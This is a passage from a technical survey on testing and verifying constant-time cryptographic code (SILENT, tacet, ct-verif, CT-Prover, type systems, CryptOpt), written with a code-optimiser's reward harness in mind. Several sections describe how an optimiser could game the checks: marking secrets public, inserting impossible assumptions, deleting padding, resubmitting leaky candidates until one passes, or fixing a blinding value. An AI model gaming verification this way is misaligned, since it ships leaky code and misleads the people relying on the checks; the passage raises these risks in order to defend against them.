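Dunsche and colleagues then reanalysed one of RTLF's suspected false alarms, from the TLS library mbedTLS. The timings were strongly correlated. SILENT, with α = 0.1 and Δ = 5, did not report a leak.

They also used SILENT to estimate how many measurements are needed to detect a difference of 100, the size RTLF had reported. A 90% detection rate would require 13,388,944, far more than the 500,000 per class in the earlier study. They concluded that RTLF's report was probably a false alarm.

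SILENT's negative result is weak evidence on its own that there was no leak. The same estimate implies that, with 500,000 measurements, SILENT would detect a real difference of 100 only about 22% of the time, so it would probably have missed the leak even if it was real. The original investigation's failure to find a cause or reproduce the difference is better evidence.

### How many measurements are enough

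SILENT can estimate the required number of measurements from a small pilot sample. The calculation needs the smallest leak the user wants to catch, μ, and the desired detection rate, p:

n = (σ × (z_p + z₁₋α) / (μ − Δ))²

Here σ measures the noise in the difference between the classes, and σ/√n is the standard error of that difference. The formula follows from the rule for reporting a leak, which requires the measured difference to exceed Δ by z₁₋α standard errors. For this to happen in a share p of the tests, the true difference must exceed Δ by a further z_p standard errors.

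The required number of measurements grows quickly as the leak gets closer to the threshold Δ. With σ = 164 cycles, α = 0.1 and p = 0.9, detecting a 20-cycle leak takes about 785 measurements per class if Δ is 5 cycles, 7,100 if Δ is 15 and 177,000 if Δ is 19. If Δ is 20, no number of measurements is enough, because the leak is no longer above the threshold.

If the user expects a leak to slow every run, SILENT takes σ from the least noisy quantile in the pilot sample. Otherwise it uses the median σ across the quantiles, which is a larger and safer estimate.

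Dunsche and colleagues tested these estimates on the first KyberSlash leak. They used a Raspberry Pi 2B with a fixed key and two inputs, one that should cause a slow division and another that should cause a fast division. They calculated each sample size from a pilot of 300 measurements, then ran SILENT on 1,000 data sets of that size. The actual leak was about 20 cycles throughout, α was 0.1 and the target detection rate was 90%.

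| Assumed leak, μ (cycles) | Threshold, Δ (cycles) | Estimated measurements | Runs in which SILENT reported a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 5 | 1,826 | 92.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 785 | 68.9% |
| 25 | 5 | 441 | 44.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 455 | 55.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 1,683 | 84.1% |
| 50 | 40 | 1,738 | 11.0% |

When the user assumed the correct leak size, the detection rate was below the target in every case. With Δ at 5 cycles and 785 measurements, the test detected the leak in 68.9% of runs. Dunsche and colleagues attribute the shortfall to data sets that were noisier than the pilot. The 92.4% detection rate met the target only because the assumed leak of 15 cycles was smaller than the real one, which more than doubled the number of measurements. According to the formula, the test should have detected a 20-cycle leak more than 99% of the time with that many measurements.

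Dunsche and colleagues call the estimate a guideline and recommend collecting somewhat more measurements than it gives, but in this experiment the user would have needed more than twice as many as the estimate. Their figure of 793 measurements for a 99% detection rate also looks too low. It is only eight more than their figure for 90%, whereas the formula gives about 1,550.

In the last row, Δ was 40 cycles, so the user had chosen to ignore a leak of this size. SILENT still reported it in 11% of runs, close to the 10% limit. In theory the rate should fall towards zero for a leak so far below the threshold, but 1,738 measurements were evidently too few. A gate with these settings would reject about one in nine candidates that had this leak, even though its designer considered the leak harmless.

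Network noise makes planning even harder. Dunsche and colleagues built a login page that hashes the password only if the username exists, so requests with known usernames take longer. They estimated μ by comparing a known username with an unknown one, and set Δ by measuring differences among unknown usernames, where there was no leak. Each estimate used 10,000 measurements.

On the same machine, SILENT needed 1,500 measurements to detect the leak (estimate: 1,002). It needed 1,200 over a local network (estimate: 1,061) and about 7,000 over a longer connection (estimate: 1,846). Between continents, the estimate of Δ was larger than the estimate of μ, so the formula could not be used to calculate a sample size. An optimiser's harness usually runs the code on its own machine, which avoids most of this noise. The harness could set Δ the same way, by comparing two sets of inputs that should take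 the same time.

### Showing that code has no large leak

A test that reports no leak may have missed one. In the KyberSlash experiment with 441 measurements, SILENT missed a real leak in more than half of the runs. Noisier timings or a smaller sample make a leaky candidate more likely to pass.

Equivalence testing reverses the hypotheses. H₀ becomes the claim that the difference is at least Δ, and the test clears the code only if the data are strong enough to reject this. For a difference in means, Dunsche and colleagues give the rule

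(|d| − Δ) / SE < z_α

With α = 0.1, z_α is −1.28, so the measured difference has to be at least 1.28 standard errors below Δ. α now limits how often the test misses a leak of Δ or more, rather than how often it raises a false alarm. Noisy data make the code harder to clear.

This requires a Δ above zero. No finite sample can show that two running times are exactly equal, because a small enough difference would produce almost identical data. The user therefore has to decide how large a leak is acceptable before the test can clear any code.

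Clearing code, which means showing that its timing difference is below Δ, can also take many more measurements. Clean code will give a measured difference within 1.64 standard errors of zero in 90% of tests. For the test to clear clean code 90% of the time, Δ has to be at least 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.93 standard errors. With the same σ of 164 cycles, that requires about 9,200 measurements per class for Δ = 5 cycles and about 580 for Δ = 20. These figures are for a single comparison. To clear code at all nine deciles, the test would have to show that the difference is below Δ at every one.

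Dunsche and colleagues see no special difficulty in reversing the hypotheses, but they give the reversed rule only for means. SILENT tests the hypotheses in the original direction, so a "No Violation" result does not prove that any leak is smaller than Δ.

### tacet's leak probability and four outcomes

*tacet* (Covarrubias, 2026), a library for testing Rust code, instead estimates the probability that a timing difference exceeds the user's threshold. It can return a result that neither passes nor fails the code.

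The method is Bayesian. According to the source file *bayes.rs*, tacet measures the difference between the classes at the nine deciles and models the errors as normally distributed. It starts with an assumed distribution of likely differences, centred on zero, updates it with the measurements, and calculates how much of the updated distribution lies above the threshold.

The user chooses the threshold by choosing an attacker. tacet offers these settings:

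| Setting | Threshold | Intended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SharedHardware | 0.4 nanoseconds | Programs that share a machine with an attacker |
| PostQuantumSentinel | 2 nanoseconds | Kyber and similar cryptography |
| AdjacentNetwork | 100 nanoseconds | Local networks and HTTP/2 services |
| RemoteNetwork | 50 microseconds | Services on the public internet |

The first setting corresponds to about two clock cycles at 5 GHz. An earlier version of tacet used 0.6 nanoseconds, also to represent about two cycles. Tacet also has a research setting with a threshold of zero, in which it reports the difference without passing or failing the code.

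The 22-nanosecond KyberSlash difference is above the first two thresholds and below the other two. A test designed for the wrong attacker could therefore accept it, however precise the measurements were.

The network thresholds also look too high by tacet's own account of which leaks are exploitable. Its *result.rs* describes differences of 10 to 100 nanoseconds as exploitable through HTTP/2, a web protocol that lets an attacker make requests arrive together and compare the order of the replies. It describes anything above 10 microseconds as easy to exploit over the internet. Yet a 20-microsecond leak would be below the RemoteNetwork threshold.

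The same file defines four outcomes for a normal test:

- **Pass:** the probability of a leak above the threshold is below 5%.
- **Fail:** the probability is above 95%.
- **Inconclusive:** tacet cannot reach either conclusion, for example because the data are too noisy, time has run out or conditions changed during the test.
- **Unmeasurable:** the function is too fast for the computer's timer.

tacet can also return Inconclusive when the probability is below 5%. Suppose the user asks for a threshold of 0.4 nanoseconds, but noise prevents tacet from measuring anything below 10. tacet then raises the threshold to 10 for the calculation. If it finds no leak above 10, it returns Inconclusive, because there could still be a leak between 0.4 and 10.

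This makes a Pass from tacet more informative than the absence of a report from dudect or SILENT. But the 5% limit depends on assumptions about the data and about how likely leaks were before the test, so it doesn't guarantee a missed-leak rate. If an optimiser produces leaks much more often than those assumptions imply, more than 5% of the candidates that pass could be leaky.

tacet's sample output shows a Pass for the cipher AES after 6,000 measurements per class. It gives a leak probability of 0.0% and a 95% range for the difference of 0 to 12.5 nanoseconds. That range is comfortably below the 100-nanosecond threshold but would not rule out a leak above 2 nanoseconds. The documentation's example for comparing secrets also uses well-chosen input classes. The secret is all zeros, one class sends all zeros and the other sends random bytes, so an early exit would produce a large difference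 between them.

The developer's documentation claims that tacet "works out of the box" in automated testing, whereas dudect is "flaky without tuning". It also says that dudect produces more false alarms as the number of samples grows, while tacet converges on the correct answer. The claim about dudect's false alarms is reasonable if detecting a real but negligible difference counts as a false alarm, but dudect raised no false alarms at any sample size in Dunsche and colleagues' experiment on identical workloads.

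The documentation for tacet's test suite lists tests of its false-alarm rate, detection rate and handling of correlated measurements, but gives no results. The claims about tacet's accuracy come only from its developer, and no one has published an independent comparison like the one for RTLF and dudect.

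## Proofs about a finished program: ct-verif and later verifiers

A timing test covers only a sample of secrets, while a verifier's proof covers all of them. But the proof applies only to the version of the program that was analysed and to the kinds of leak included in the verifier's leakage model.

### Constant time as a property of pairs of runs

A single run cannot show a leak. If `equal_early` rejects a guess after two comparisons, that reveals something only because a different secret would have made it stop after one or three. Almeida and colleagues, who built ct-verif, therefore define constant time by comparing runs. Each run produces a trace, which is the sequence of everything the leakage model lets an attacker observe. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same trace:

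pub(a) = pub(b) ⟹ L(a) = L(b)

Here a and b are two complete sets of inputs, pub(a) is the public part of a, and L(a) is the trace that a produces.

Suppose the attacker's guess is `oaaa`, which is public because the attacker chose it. If the trace records only whether each comparison finds a mismatch, the secret `oops` produces (no, yes) and the secret `pops` produces (yes). The public inputs are the same but the traces differ, so `equal_early` is not constant-time. The trace of `equal_ct` contains only loop checks and memory addresses, which depend on the length and location of the arrays.

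### How ct-verif builds a product program

Most verification tools check single runs, for example to prove that a program never violates an assertion. ct-verif turns the question about two runs into a question of this kind by building a product program, which runs two copies of the original in step:

1. It duplicates every variable, so that each copy has its own memory.
2. It assumes at the start that both copies have the same public inputs. Their secrets may differ.
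3. Before each branch, it asserts that the branch condition has the same value in both copies. Before each memory access, it asserts that the addresses are equal.
4. It passes the result to Boogie, a general-purpose verifier, which uses a logic solver to look for inputs that violate an assertion.

For `equal_early`, a simplified product program looks like this:

```c
int product_early(const uint8_t *s1, const uint8_t *s2,
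                  const uint8_t *guess, size_t n)
{
    for (size_t k = 0; k < n; k++) {
        assert((s1[k] != guess[k]) == (s2[k] != guess[k]));
        if (s1[k] != guess[k])
            return 0;
    }
    return 1;
}
```

The two copies have separate secrets, `s1` and `s2`. They share `guess`, `n` and `k` here because these always have the same values in both. The full version also has assertions about the loop condition and the addresses, which hold for the same reason.

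The assertion about the bytes fails. With a length of 1 and the guess `o`, the solver can set the first secret to `o` and the second to `p`. The first copy then finds no mismatch and the second finds one, so the two sides of the assertion differ.

The product of `equal_ct` has no such assertion, because the function never branches on a byte of the secret. The two copies of `diff` can hold different values, but no branch condition or address depends on them. To prove the remaining assertions for every possible length, the verifier needs a loop invariant, a fact true at the start of every iteration. ct-verif generates invariants automatically by proposing that certain variables are equal in both copies. Here it is enough that `k` and `n` each have the same value in both copies.

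The copies can share one path through the code because ct-verif checks that they agree on each branch condition before taking the branch. If they disagree, it has already found a leak. Running the program twice in a row would be much harder to analyse, because a program with 1,000 possible paths would have up to a million pairs of paths, while its product program still has 1,000.

Almeida and colleagues prove that, for a program with no errors of its own, the assertions all hold exactly when the program is constant-time. They checked this proof in the Coq proof assistant for a small language with loops, branches and arrays. The Coq proof does not cover the compiler, several translations and solver that the practical tool adds.

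### What ct-verif proved, and how long it took

ct-verif works on LLVM code, the intermediate language that the Clang compiler uses between C and machine code. It analyses this code after most of the compiler's optimisations, so it can detect leaks that those optimisations introduce. Almeida and colleagues ran it on a 2.7 GHz Intel i7 with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives some of their times in seconds.

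| Code | Building the product | Verifying it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NaCl, Salsa20 cipher | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| NaCl, ChaCha20 cipher | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| NaCl, SHA-512 block function | 39.5 | 4.3 |
| OpenSSL, decryption of TLS records | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| The same task, using NaCl's ciphers | 24.6 | 92.6 |
| FourQ, point normalisation | 7.9 for the whole library | 156.5 |
| curve25519-donna, key exchange | 10.2 | 457.0 |

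The OpenSSL proof does not cover the AES cipher or the SHA-1 hash, because OpenSSL implements both in assembly language, which ct-verif did not analyse. The proof therefore shows only that any leak must come from those two routines, and Almeida and colleagues note that the AES routine does access memory at secret-dependent addresses.

These times are acceptable for a library that changes a few times a year, and Amazon runs ct-verif automatically on changes to s2n. But an optimiser may submit thousands of candidates, and at 457 seconds each, verifying 1,000 versions of the key exchange would take more than five days on one machine.

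### Who decides what is secret

ct-verif treats an input as secret unless someone marks it as public. CRoCS, a security research centre at Masaryk University, explains the markings with a key-exchange function. A small wrapper around the function declares that the addresses of all three arrays are public, as are the contents of the array that holds the base point, a fixed starting value. It leaves the contents of the private key unmarked. It also states that the private key does not overlap with the other arrays, and that the function may reveal its output, the public key.

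Marking outputs as public matters because some code branches on a result that the attacker will learn anyway. NaCl's decryption function first checks whether a message is authentic and returns early if it is not. This branch depends on the secret key, but the program then reports the failure, so the timing reveals nothing more. ct-verif can accept such code if the user marks the result as a public output. It then compares only pairs of runs that have the same public inputs and public outputs.

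The early exit in `equal_early` is still unacceptable when the function's result is marked as public. With the guess `aa`, the secrets `ba` and `ab` both produce the result 0, but the first run stops after one comparison and the second after two. When a branch may depend on a public output, ct-verif runs the copies separately through that code, records what each reveals and compares the records. Here the records would be (yes) and (no, yes), so the proof would fail.

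Deciding what may be public can be difficult. OpenSSL has a function that checks the padding of an RSA message and returns the message's length, or −1 if the padding is invalid. Once Almeida and colleagues had marked the return value as public, ct-verif verified the function in under a second. But that value reveals whether the padding was valid, and padding attacks exploit that information. The proof is useful only if the rest of the application can safely reveal it, which ct-verif cannot check from this function alone.

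An optimiser must therefore not write these markings itself. If it could mark the contents of `secret` as public, the product program would assume that `s1` and `s2` were equal, and `equal_early` would pass. The proof would be correct, but only under the assumption that the contents of `secret` are public.

A false assumption would undermine the check even more. ct-verif's underlying tool lets programmers add assumptions to help with difficult proofs, and the verifier ignores any run that contradicts them. If a candidate included an impossible assumption, the verifier would have no runs left to check, so every later assertion would pass. The harness should keep the wrapper in a file that the optimiser cannot edit, and reject candidates that contain verification commands.

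To save work, ct-verif lets users mark the branches that may depend on a public output. This kind of marking is less dangerous because, by Almeida and colleagues' theorem, a wrong mark cannot make leaky code pass. ct-verif still compares what both copies reveal at that branch.

### CT-Prover: a cheap analysis first

*Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (Cai, Song and Chen, 2024) presents CT-Prover, which tries to avoid building the product program. It first uses taint analysis to mark the secret inputs and every variable computed from them. If no marked variable reaches a branch condition or an address, the program is constant-time.

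CT-Prover's first taint analysis is fast but imprecise. In one implementation of ChaCha20, an array holds the secret key in its first 12 cells and public values in the other four. The program branches on one of the public values, but the first analysis marks the whole array as secret and so cannot rule out a leak there. CT-Prover then uses a slower taint analysis that tracks each cell separately.

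Even this fails on an expression such as `k ^ p ^ k`, where the secret `k` cancels out. Showing that the result does not depend on `k` requires comparing two runs, so CT-Prover builds a full product program for the cases the taint analyses could not resolve.

Cai and colleagues tested CT-Prover on 87 programs from cryptographic libraries and proved 72 of them constant-time. ct-verif failed to prove 16 of those 72, running out of time after an hour on 14 and giving inconclusive results on two. On the other 56, CT-Prover was about 50 times faster than ct-verif. The first taint analysis was enough for 70 of the 72 and the second resolved the other two, so none of them needed the full product.

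The remaining 15 programs leaked, including four from the BearSSL library that its developers had claimed were constant-time. In one of these, a loop skipped the leading zero bytes of a secret prime number, so its running time depended on how many there were. BearSSL's developers confirmed the reports.

In the same comparison, CT-Prover found 32 leaks in each of two AES routines from BearSSL, while ct-verif reported none. Cai and colleagues explain that ct-verif can skip part of a program, such as the body of a loop, when it fails to prove one of its own invariants. A harness should therefore clear a candidate only when the proof is complete, and treat an unfinished proof as inconclusive even if ct-verif reports no leaks.

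### CT-LLVM: whole libraries without markings

CT-LLVM also uses taint analysis, but it runs as a compiler plugin and does not require the user to mark secrets. By default, it treats every argument of every function as secret and reports on each argument separately. A harness could keep a list of the secret arguments and ignore reports about the others.

Zhang and Barthe (2025) ran *CT-LLVM* on nine cryptographic libraries. It took less than five minutes on OpenSSL, which has 14,351 functions. But on average it could analyse only 36% of a library's functions well enough to prove anything about them. It cleared 61% of these. Most of the functions it could not analyse either called functions through pointers, so the target was unknown, or called functions not defined in the same file.

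CT-LLVM has a second mode that covers more code by assuming that such calls are harmless. This mode can find leaks but cannot show that there are none, so a gate would have to use the stricter mode.

Their test on Kyber shows what the stricter mode rejects. CT-LLVM analysed 41 functions in 5.5 seconds and cleared 30. The other 11 failed for the following reasons:

- Five used rejection sampling and therefore branched on random numbers. Zhang and Barthe consider this safe under a probabilistic definition of constant time.
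- Four contained an instruction that chooses between two values, which the compiler might later turn into a branch. In this case, Zhang and Barthe found that it did not.
- One had a running time that depended on the length of an array. This would be a leak only if the length were secret.
- One was a false alarm, because the analysis could not tell that two array positions were always different.

Zhang and Barthe count only the last as a false positive. A gate that gave no reward for any of the 11 would still reject about a quarter of the functions, though none of those 11 has a demonstrated leak.

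### Binsec/Rel and SCOUT-CT: checking the binary

ct-verif, CT-Prover and CT-LLVM all analyse code before the compiler has finished with it. Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2022), in *Binsec/Rel*, instead analyse the finished binary, for x86 or ARM processors. Their tool uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. At each branch, a solver works out which directions are possible, and the tool explores each of them. Binsec/Rel follows two runs along the same path and asks the solver whether different secrets could change the next branch or address. If so, it returns the inputs that reveal the leak.

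It analysed about 23 million instructions in 98 minutes, in an evaluation of 338 cryptographic implementations. But its proofs hold only up to a chosen depth, since the tool cannot follow a loop forever. For example, a proof of `equal_ct` for 16-byte secrets might not cover 32-byte ones.

*SCOUT-CT* (Maier, Pasche and colleagues, 2026) also analyses binaries, and helps users decide which leak reports to believe. It uses taint analysis and records every point where it loses precision. It labels a report as confirmed if the report doesn't depend on any of these approximations. Confirmed leaks are guaranteed to be real unless they are in code that can never run. SCOUT-CT found all 98 leaks in a benchmark and confirmed 97 of them. A reward harness could treat a confirmed report as a leak and an unconfirmed one as inconclusive.

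Verifiers can also be hard to set up correctly. Maier and colleagues corrected their evaluation of Binsec/Rel in July 2026, after the tool's developers showed them how to configure it.

### Leaks that appear after the check

Almeida and colleagues argue that LLVM code is close enough to machine code for verifying it to give high confidence, because the last stage of compilation generally preserves the program's branches. But Daniel and colleagues found that late stages of Clang added leaks to programs that an LLVM-level verifier had cleared, as did GCC with its optimisations turned off. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) trace leaks that compilers introduce to a small set of optimisation steps.

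Compiler settings also matter. Cai and colleagues compiled their test programs without optimisation to avoid leaks introduced by the compiler. An optimiser's harness would normally time an optimised build, so a proof about an unoptimised build would apply to different machine code. The safest approach is to verify the same binary that the harness times.

Checking a binary by first decompiling it to LLVM code is unreliable because the decompiler can remove leaks. In *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) tried this on a compiled version of Kyber that branched on bits of a secret message. The decompiler replaced the branch with an instruction that selects a value without branching. ct-verif then correctly accepted the decompiled program as constant-time, but the binary still leaked. In further tests on small examples, each of five decompilers removed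 at least one leak.

The same mistake can occur inside a verifier. ct-verif and Binsec/Rel both convert a program into another form before analysing it, and Arranz-Olmos and colleagues constructed leaky programs that passed because the conversion had removed the leak. They do not think this invalidates either tool for ordinary code. The problem is more serious for an optimiser, because its search favours any fast program that the verifier accepts.

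### Loops and shared memory

Verifiers fail to prove some leak-free programs safe because they cannot find the right loop invariant. One example is a function that raises numbers to a power in a library for constant-time arithmetic. It reads the digits of a string and stops at the end. Its loop has an early exit, which is harmless because the part of the string that it reads is always public. ct-verif could not prove this until Almeida and colleagues wrote the invariant by hand. They expected tools based on taint analysis to reject the function, but CT-Prover later verified it with taint analysis alone in 0.64 seconds.

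Memory causes similar problems. If a program writes a secret through one pointer and reads through another, the verifier must determine whether both can refer to the same place. If it can't rule this out, a sound verifier must assume they can, and may then treat public data as secret. Under this assumption, CT-LLVM produced 98 reports for one implementation of the ECDSA signature scheme, of which 42 were false alarms. ct-verif had trouble with NaCl's complete SHA-256 function because the function stores secret and public values in the same block of memory.

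### Hardware effects outside the leakage model

A proof cannot rule out leaks that its leakage model omits. ct-verif and CT-Prover check branches and addresses but not variable-time instructions, so they would not report KyberSlash's secret-dependent division. CT-LLVM checks for such instructions and reported the division. Almeida and colleagues' method could handle it too, with an extra assertion that the numbers being divided have the same size in both copies. Someone would first have to list the instructions whose timing varies on the target processor.

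Spectre is harder to include. When a processor wrongly guesses the outcome of a branch, it discards the results of the instructions it ran on that guess, but any memory they read may still be in the cache. If a program checks that an index is within an array before using it, the processor might briefly skip the check, read a secret beyond the end of the array and use that secret as an address. The product program follows only paths the original program can really take, so it has no assertion about that address. Verifying code against Spectre requires a model that includes the discarded instructions. Cai and colleagues note that most tools that do this assume the program is already constant-time in the ordinary sense.

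Hertzbleed can affect code even when both copies execute the same instructions at the same addresses. Processors lower their clock frequency to limit power draw, which depends partly on the data they are processing. The program can therefore run at a lower frequency, and take longer, with one secret than with another, even though every assertion in the product program still holds. A timing test on the real machine could in principle detect the difference if it took enough measurements and its input classes contained the right secrets.

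### A verdict without measurement noise

Defenders of verification can reply that its errors are at least repeatable. Zhang and Barthe point out that neither statistical tests nor tools that record individual runs can guarantee that code has no leaks. If a statistical test has a 90% detection rate, a leaky candidate has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, so an optimiser could keep resubmitting it until it passes. A verifier with fixed settings gives the same verdict on the same code each time, unless it is close to its time limit and the machine happens to be slower.

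A proof also doesn't depend on someone choosing the right input classes. CT-Prover found BearSSL's leak of leading zeros without running the program on any input, whereas a timing test would have needed classes of keys with different numbers of leading zeros.

Programmers can reduce the number of inconclusive results by writing code that a verifier can analyse. CT-LLVM could analyse 70% of the functions in BearSSL but only 17% of those in s2n, which relies on outside libraries for its cryptography. Zhang and Barthe attribute BearSSL's result to its limited use of function pointers and external functions. An optimiser might learn to write such code if its reward depended on a completed proof, but it would have to give up any faster code that had no leaks but that the verifier could not analyse.

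## Languages and program generators that admit only constant-time code

A verifier has to analyse whatever code it receives, and it sometimes fails to verify code that has no leak. Some programming languages avoid this by accepting only programs in a form that is easy to check. An optimiser working in such a language gets no reward for a leaky candidate, because the candidate does not compile. A program generator can be stricter and search only among constant-time programs, so it never produces a leaky candidate.

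### How a type checker follows a secret

In an information-flow type system, every variable has a label, public or secret. The programmer labels the inputs and outputs, and the checker follows the labels through the program. Information may flow from public to secret variables, but not the reverse. An expression is secret if any variable in it is secret.

Three rules matter most for constant-time code. In these rules, Γ is the list of labels, where Γ(x) is the label of the variable x and Γ(a) is the label of the contents of the array a. The label ℓ can be either public or secret, and public is lower than secret.

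```
Γ ⊢ e : ℓ        ℓ ≤ Γ(x)
---------------------------------      (assignment)
Γ ⊢ x = e

Γ ⊢ e : public    Γ ⊢ c    Γ ⊢ c'
---------------------------------      (branch)
Γ ⊢ if (e) c else c'

Γ ⊢ i : public
---------------------------------      (array read)
Γ ⊢ a[i] : Γ(a)
```

Each rule has its conditions above the line and its conclusion below. An assignment passes if the variable's label is at least as high as the expression's. A branch or loop passes if its condition is public and all the code inside it passes. Array reads and writes need a public index. A value read from an array has the label of the array's contents, and a value written to it must have a label no higher than that. Where division takes a variable time, its operands must also be public.

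The index rule also stops leaks that have nothing to do with timing. In *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, Smith gives a program that writes a 1 at a secret position in an array of zeros, then recovers the secret by searching the array for the 1. The rule rejects the program at the first write.

The next program copies either `a` or `b` into `out`, depending on a secret bit, and then does two things it should not:

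```c
1  mask = 0 - bit;                    /* all ones if bit is 1 */
2  for (k = 0; k < n; k++) {
3      d = a[k] ^ b[k];
4      out[k] = b[k] ^ (mask & d);
5  }
6  if (bit) copies = copies + 1;
7  first = table[out[0]];
```

The length `n`, the counter `k` and the contents of `table` are public. All other variables are secret, as are the contents of `a`, `b` and `out`.

| Line | What the checker finds | Result |
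| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `bit` is secret, so the expression is secret, and `mask` may hold it | Accept |
| 2 | The loop condition compares two public values | Accept |
| 3 | The index is public and the contents are secret, so `d` has to be secret, and it is | Accept |
| 4 | The index is public, and `out` may hold secret values | Accept |
| 6 | The branch condition is secret | Reject |
| 7 | The index is secret | Reject |

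Line 6 is easy to repair, since `copies = copies + bit` gives the same result without a branch. Line 7 takes more work, because the program has to read every cell of `table` and use a mask to keep the right one.

An accepted program is constant-time because any two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets take the same path and access the same addresses. Public variables receive only values computed from other public values, so they are the same in both runs, and all branch conditions and indices are public. The checker needs no logic solver or loop invariants to establish this. It checks one statement at a time and can report the exact line where a candidate fails, which is useful feedback for an optimiser.

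### The 1996 type system and the timing leaks it allowed

Dorothy Denning introduced the idea of labelling variables and checking flows between them in the 1970s, but justified the method only informally. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) turned it into typing rules in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*. They proved that if two runs of an accepted program start with the same public values and both finish successfully, they end with the same public values.

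Their branch rule is looser than the one above, allowing a secret condition as long as neither arm assigns to a public variable. For example, the statement `if x = 1 then y := 1 else y := 0`, where x is 0 or 1, copies x into y without assigning x to anything. The rule rejects this statement if x is secret and y is public, but accepts it if both are secret, because nobody can learn x from the public variables afterwards.

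That does not protect against an attacker who measures running time. Volpano and colleagues say arrays would be easy to add to their language. With arrays, a version of `equal_early` that kept its position and its result in secret variables would pass their checker, even though it exits early.

*Eliminating Covert Flows with Minimum Typings*, a follow-up by Volpano and Smith, shows an attack that the first system allowed. A Java applet asks for a password and starts one thread for each character. Each thread tries the letters in turn and reports each wrong one over the network ("not a", "not b"). When it reaches the right letter it loops forever, so whoever runs the server can work out the letter from where the reports stop. To prevent this, the new system requires every loop condition to be public.

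Volpano and Smith then consider requiring the same of every `if`. They say this would basically rule out timing channels, but worry that it may make the system "too restrictive to be practical". That requirement is now the first rule of constant-time code. The language they analysed had no arrays, so the second rule was outside their scope.

Johan Agat proposed a less restrictive method in 2000. As Barthe, Rezk and Warnier describe it, a program transformation pads branches with dummy instructions that take exactly as long as real ones, so that the program takes the same time whichever branch it follows. In the variant called cross-copying, each branch also runs a dummy copy of the other. If one branch takes 10 units of time and the other 100, every run takes 110.

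Agat's guarantee holds only if the dummy instructions take the same time on the processor as the real ones, so Mantel and Starostin (2015) measured how much security and how much overhead cross-copying and three similar transformations add in practice. The padded program still branches on the secret, so it breaks the first rule, and an attacker who watches the cache may be able to tell which arm ran. Padding is also an obvious target for an optimiser, because the dummy instructions don't affect the output and deleting them makes the program faster while it still passes every output test.

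### FaCT and Jasmin: what reaches the processor

A check on source code protects nobody if the compiler undoes it. The modern languages differ mainly in how far down their guarantee reaches.

FaCT, a small language for cryptographic routines, lets programmers write ordinary `if` and `return` statements even when they depend on secrets. Its type system identifies the branches that depend on secrets, and its compiler replaces them with code that computes both outcomes and selects one with a mask. If `equal_early` were written in FaCT, the compiled function would go through all `n` bytes even after the result was fixed at 0. The early exit would bring no speedup, so a reward for speed would give the optimiser no reason to write one.

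FaCT's compiler produces LLVM code and leaves the last steps of compilation to LLVM. Its guarantee therefore ends roughly where ct-verif's does, so a harness that used FaCT would still need to check the binary.

Jasmin is a lower-level language. It resembles assembly with named variables and structured loops, and the programmer chooses most of the instructions. Its checker rejects branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets instead of translating them. Researchers have proved in Coq that the Jasmin compiler preserves a program's results and its constant-time property, so a program that passes the checker yields assembly that is constant-time under the same leakage model. The compiler's output needs no separate check, provided that the harness times exactly that output.

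Both guarantees are relative to a leakage model, and a type system can offer several models. Njungle and colleagues mention an earlier type system by Almeida and others that has separate policies for paths, addresses and operands. The division in KyberSlash satisfies the path and address policies but violates the operand policy. However, a checker that enforces the operand policy on source code would reject that division in every build, including the many in which the compiler replaces it with a harmless multiplication.

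A policy might also be more lenient than the usual rules, for example by assuming that an attacker can see which cache line a program reads but not which byte within the line. A secret index into a table that fits in one line would then be acceptable. To apply such a policy, a checker has to consider the table's size and alignment as well as the labels. The compiler must also keep the table aligned, or the guarantee won't hold for the compiled code.

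### Safe code that a type checker rejects

Even `equal_ct` causes a problem under the strict rules. Its result depends on the secret, so the result is labelled secret. The server must then branch on that result to accept or reject the visitor, and the checker does not allow the branch.

Languages such as FaCT and Jasmin let the programmer declassify a value, changing its label from secret to public. This is practical but weakens what the type system proves. Volpano and colleagues discuss a similar operator, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, and conclude that their theorem no longer holds in a language that includes it. They found it hard to describe what the analysis would still guarantee.

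A more expensive case comes from modular inversion, which many signature schemes use. Given a secret number s and a public prime p, the program needs the number that gives 1 when multiplied by s modulo p. The fastest methods take a different number of steps for different inputs. Programmers can use them safely by blinding the secret:

1. Pick a fresh random number r between 1 and p − 1.
2. Compute u = s · r mod p.
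3. Invert u with the fast method.
4. Multiply the result by r, which gives the inverse of s.

The running time of step 3 reveals something about u, but u carries no information about s. With p = 7 and s = 3, the six possible values of r give u = 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. With s = 5, they give 5, 3, 1, 6, 4 and 2. Either way, u is equally likely to be any nonzero value.

A type checker doesn't account for this. It labels u as secret because the program computes u from s, and it rejects the first branch of the fast method. These systems generally have trouble with randomness, and Volpano and colleagues note that their theorem also no longer holds if a random-number generator is added to their language.

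The usual alternative is to raise s to the power p − 2, which also gives the inverse. The checker accepts this code because the exponent is public, so the program may branch on its bits. For a 255-bit prime, this takes 254 squarings and some further multiplications. An optimiser confined to code that the checker accepts has to use this slower method, although a faster safe one exists.

The optimiser could use the faster method if it were allowed to declassify u. But if it then set r to 1 every time, the output would still be correct, the program would skip generating a random number, and u would equal s. The checker would accept the fast inversion because u is now public, even though the inversion's running time would depend directly on the secret. The optimiser therefore must not control declassification, just as it must not control the secrecy annotations that ct-verif relies on. In this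 case, it must not control the code that generates r either.

### CryptOpt's search through straight-line code

A type checker filters candidates after an optimiser has written them. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) instead starts its search from constant-time code and makes only changes that keep it constant-time. It uses random mutation, not a language model.

The starting material comes from Fiat Cryptography, a framework that generates code for arithmetic modulo large primes, together with a Coq proof that the arithmetic is right. Its programs are straight-line code, with no branches and no loops, just a sequence of additions, multiplications and similar operations. CryptOpt turns such a program into assembly as follows:

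1. It writes a first version, choosing at random among the valid orders of the operations and among the instructions that can carry out each one.
2. It makes one random change. It either moves an operation to another place where its inputs are ready and nothing yet needs its result, or swaps an instruction for an equivalent one, such as one addition instruction for another.
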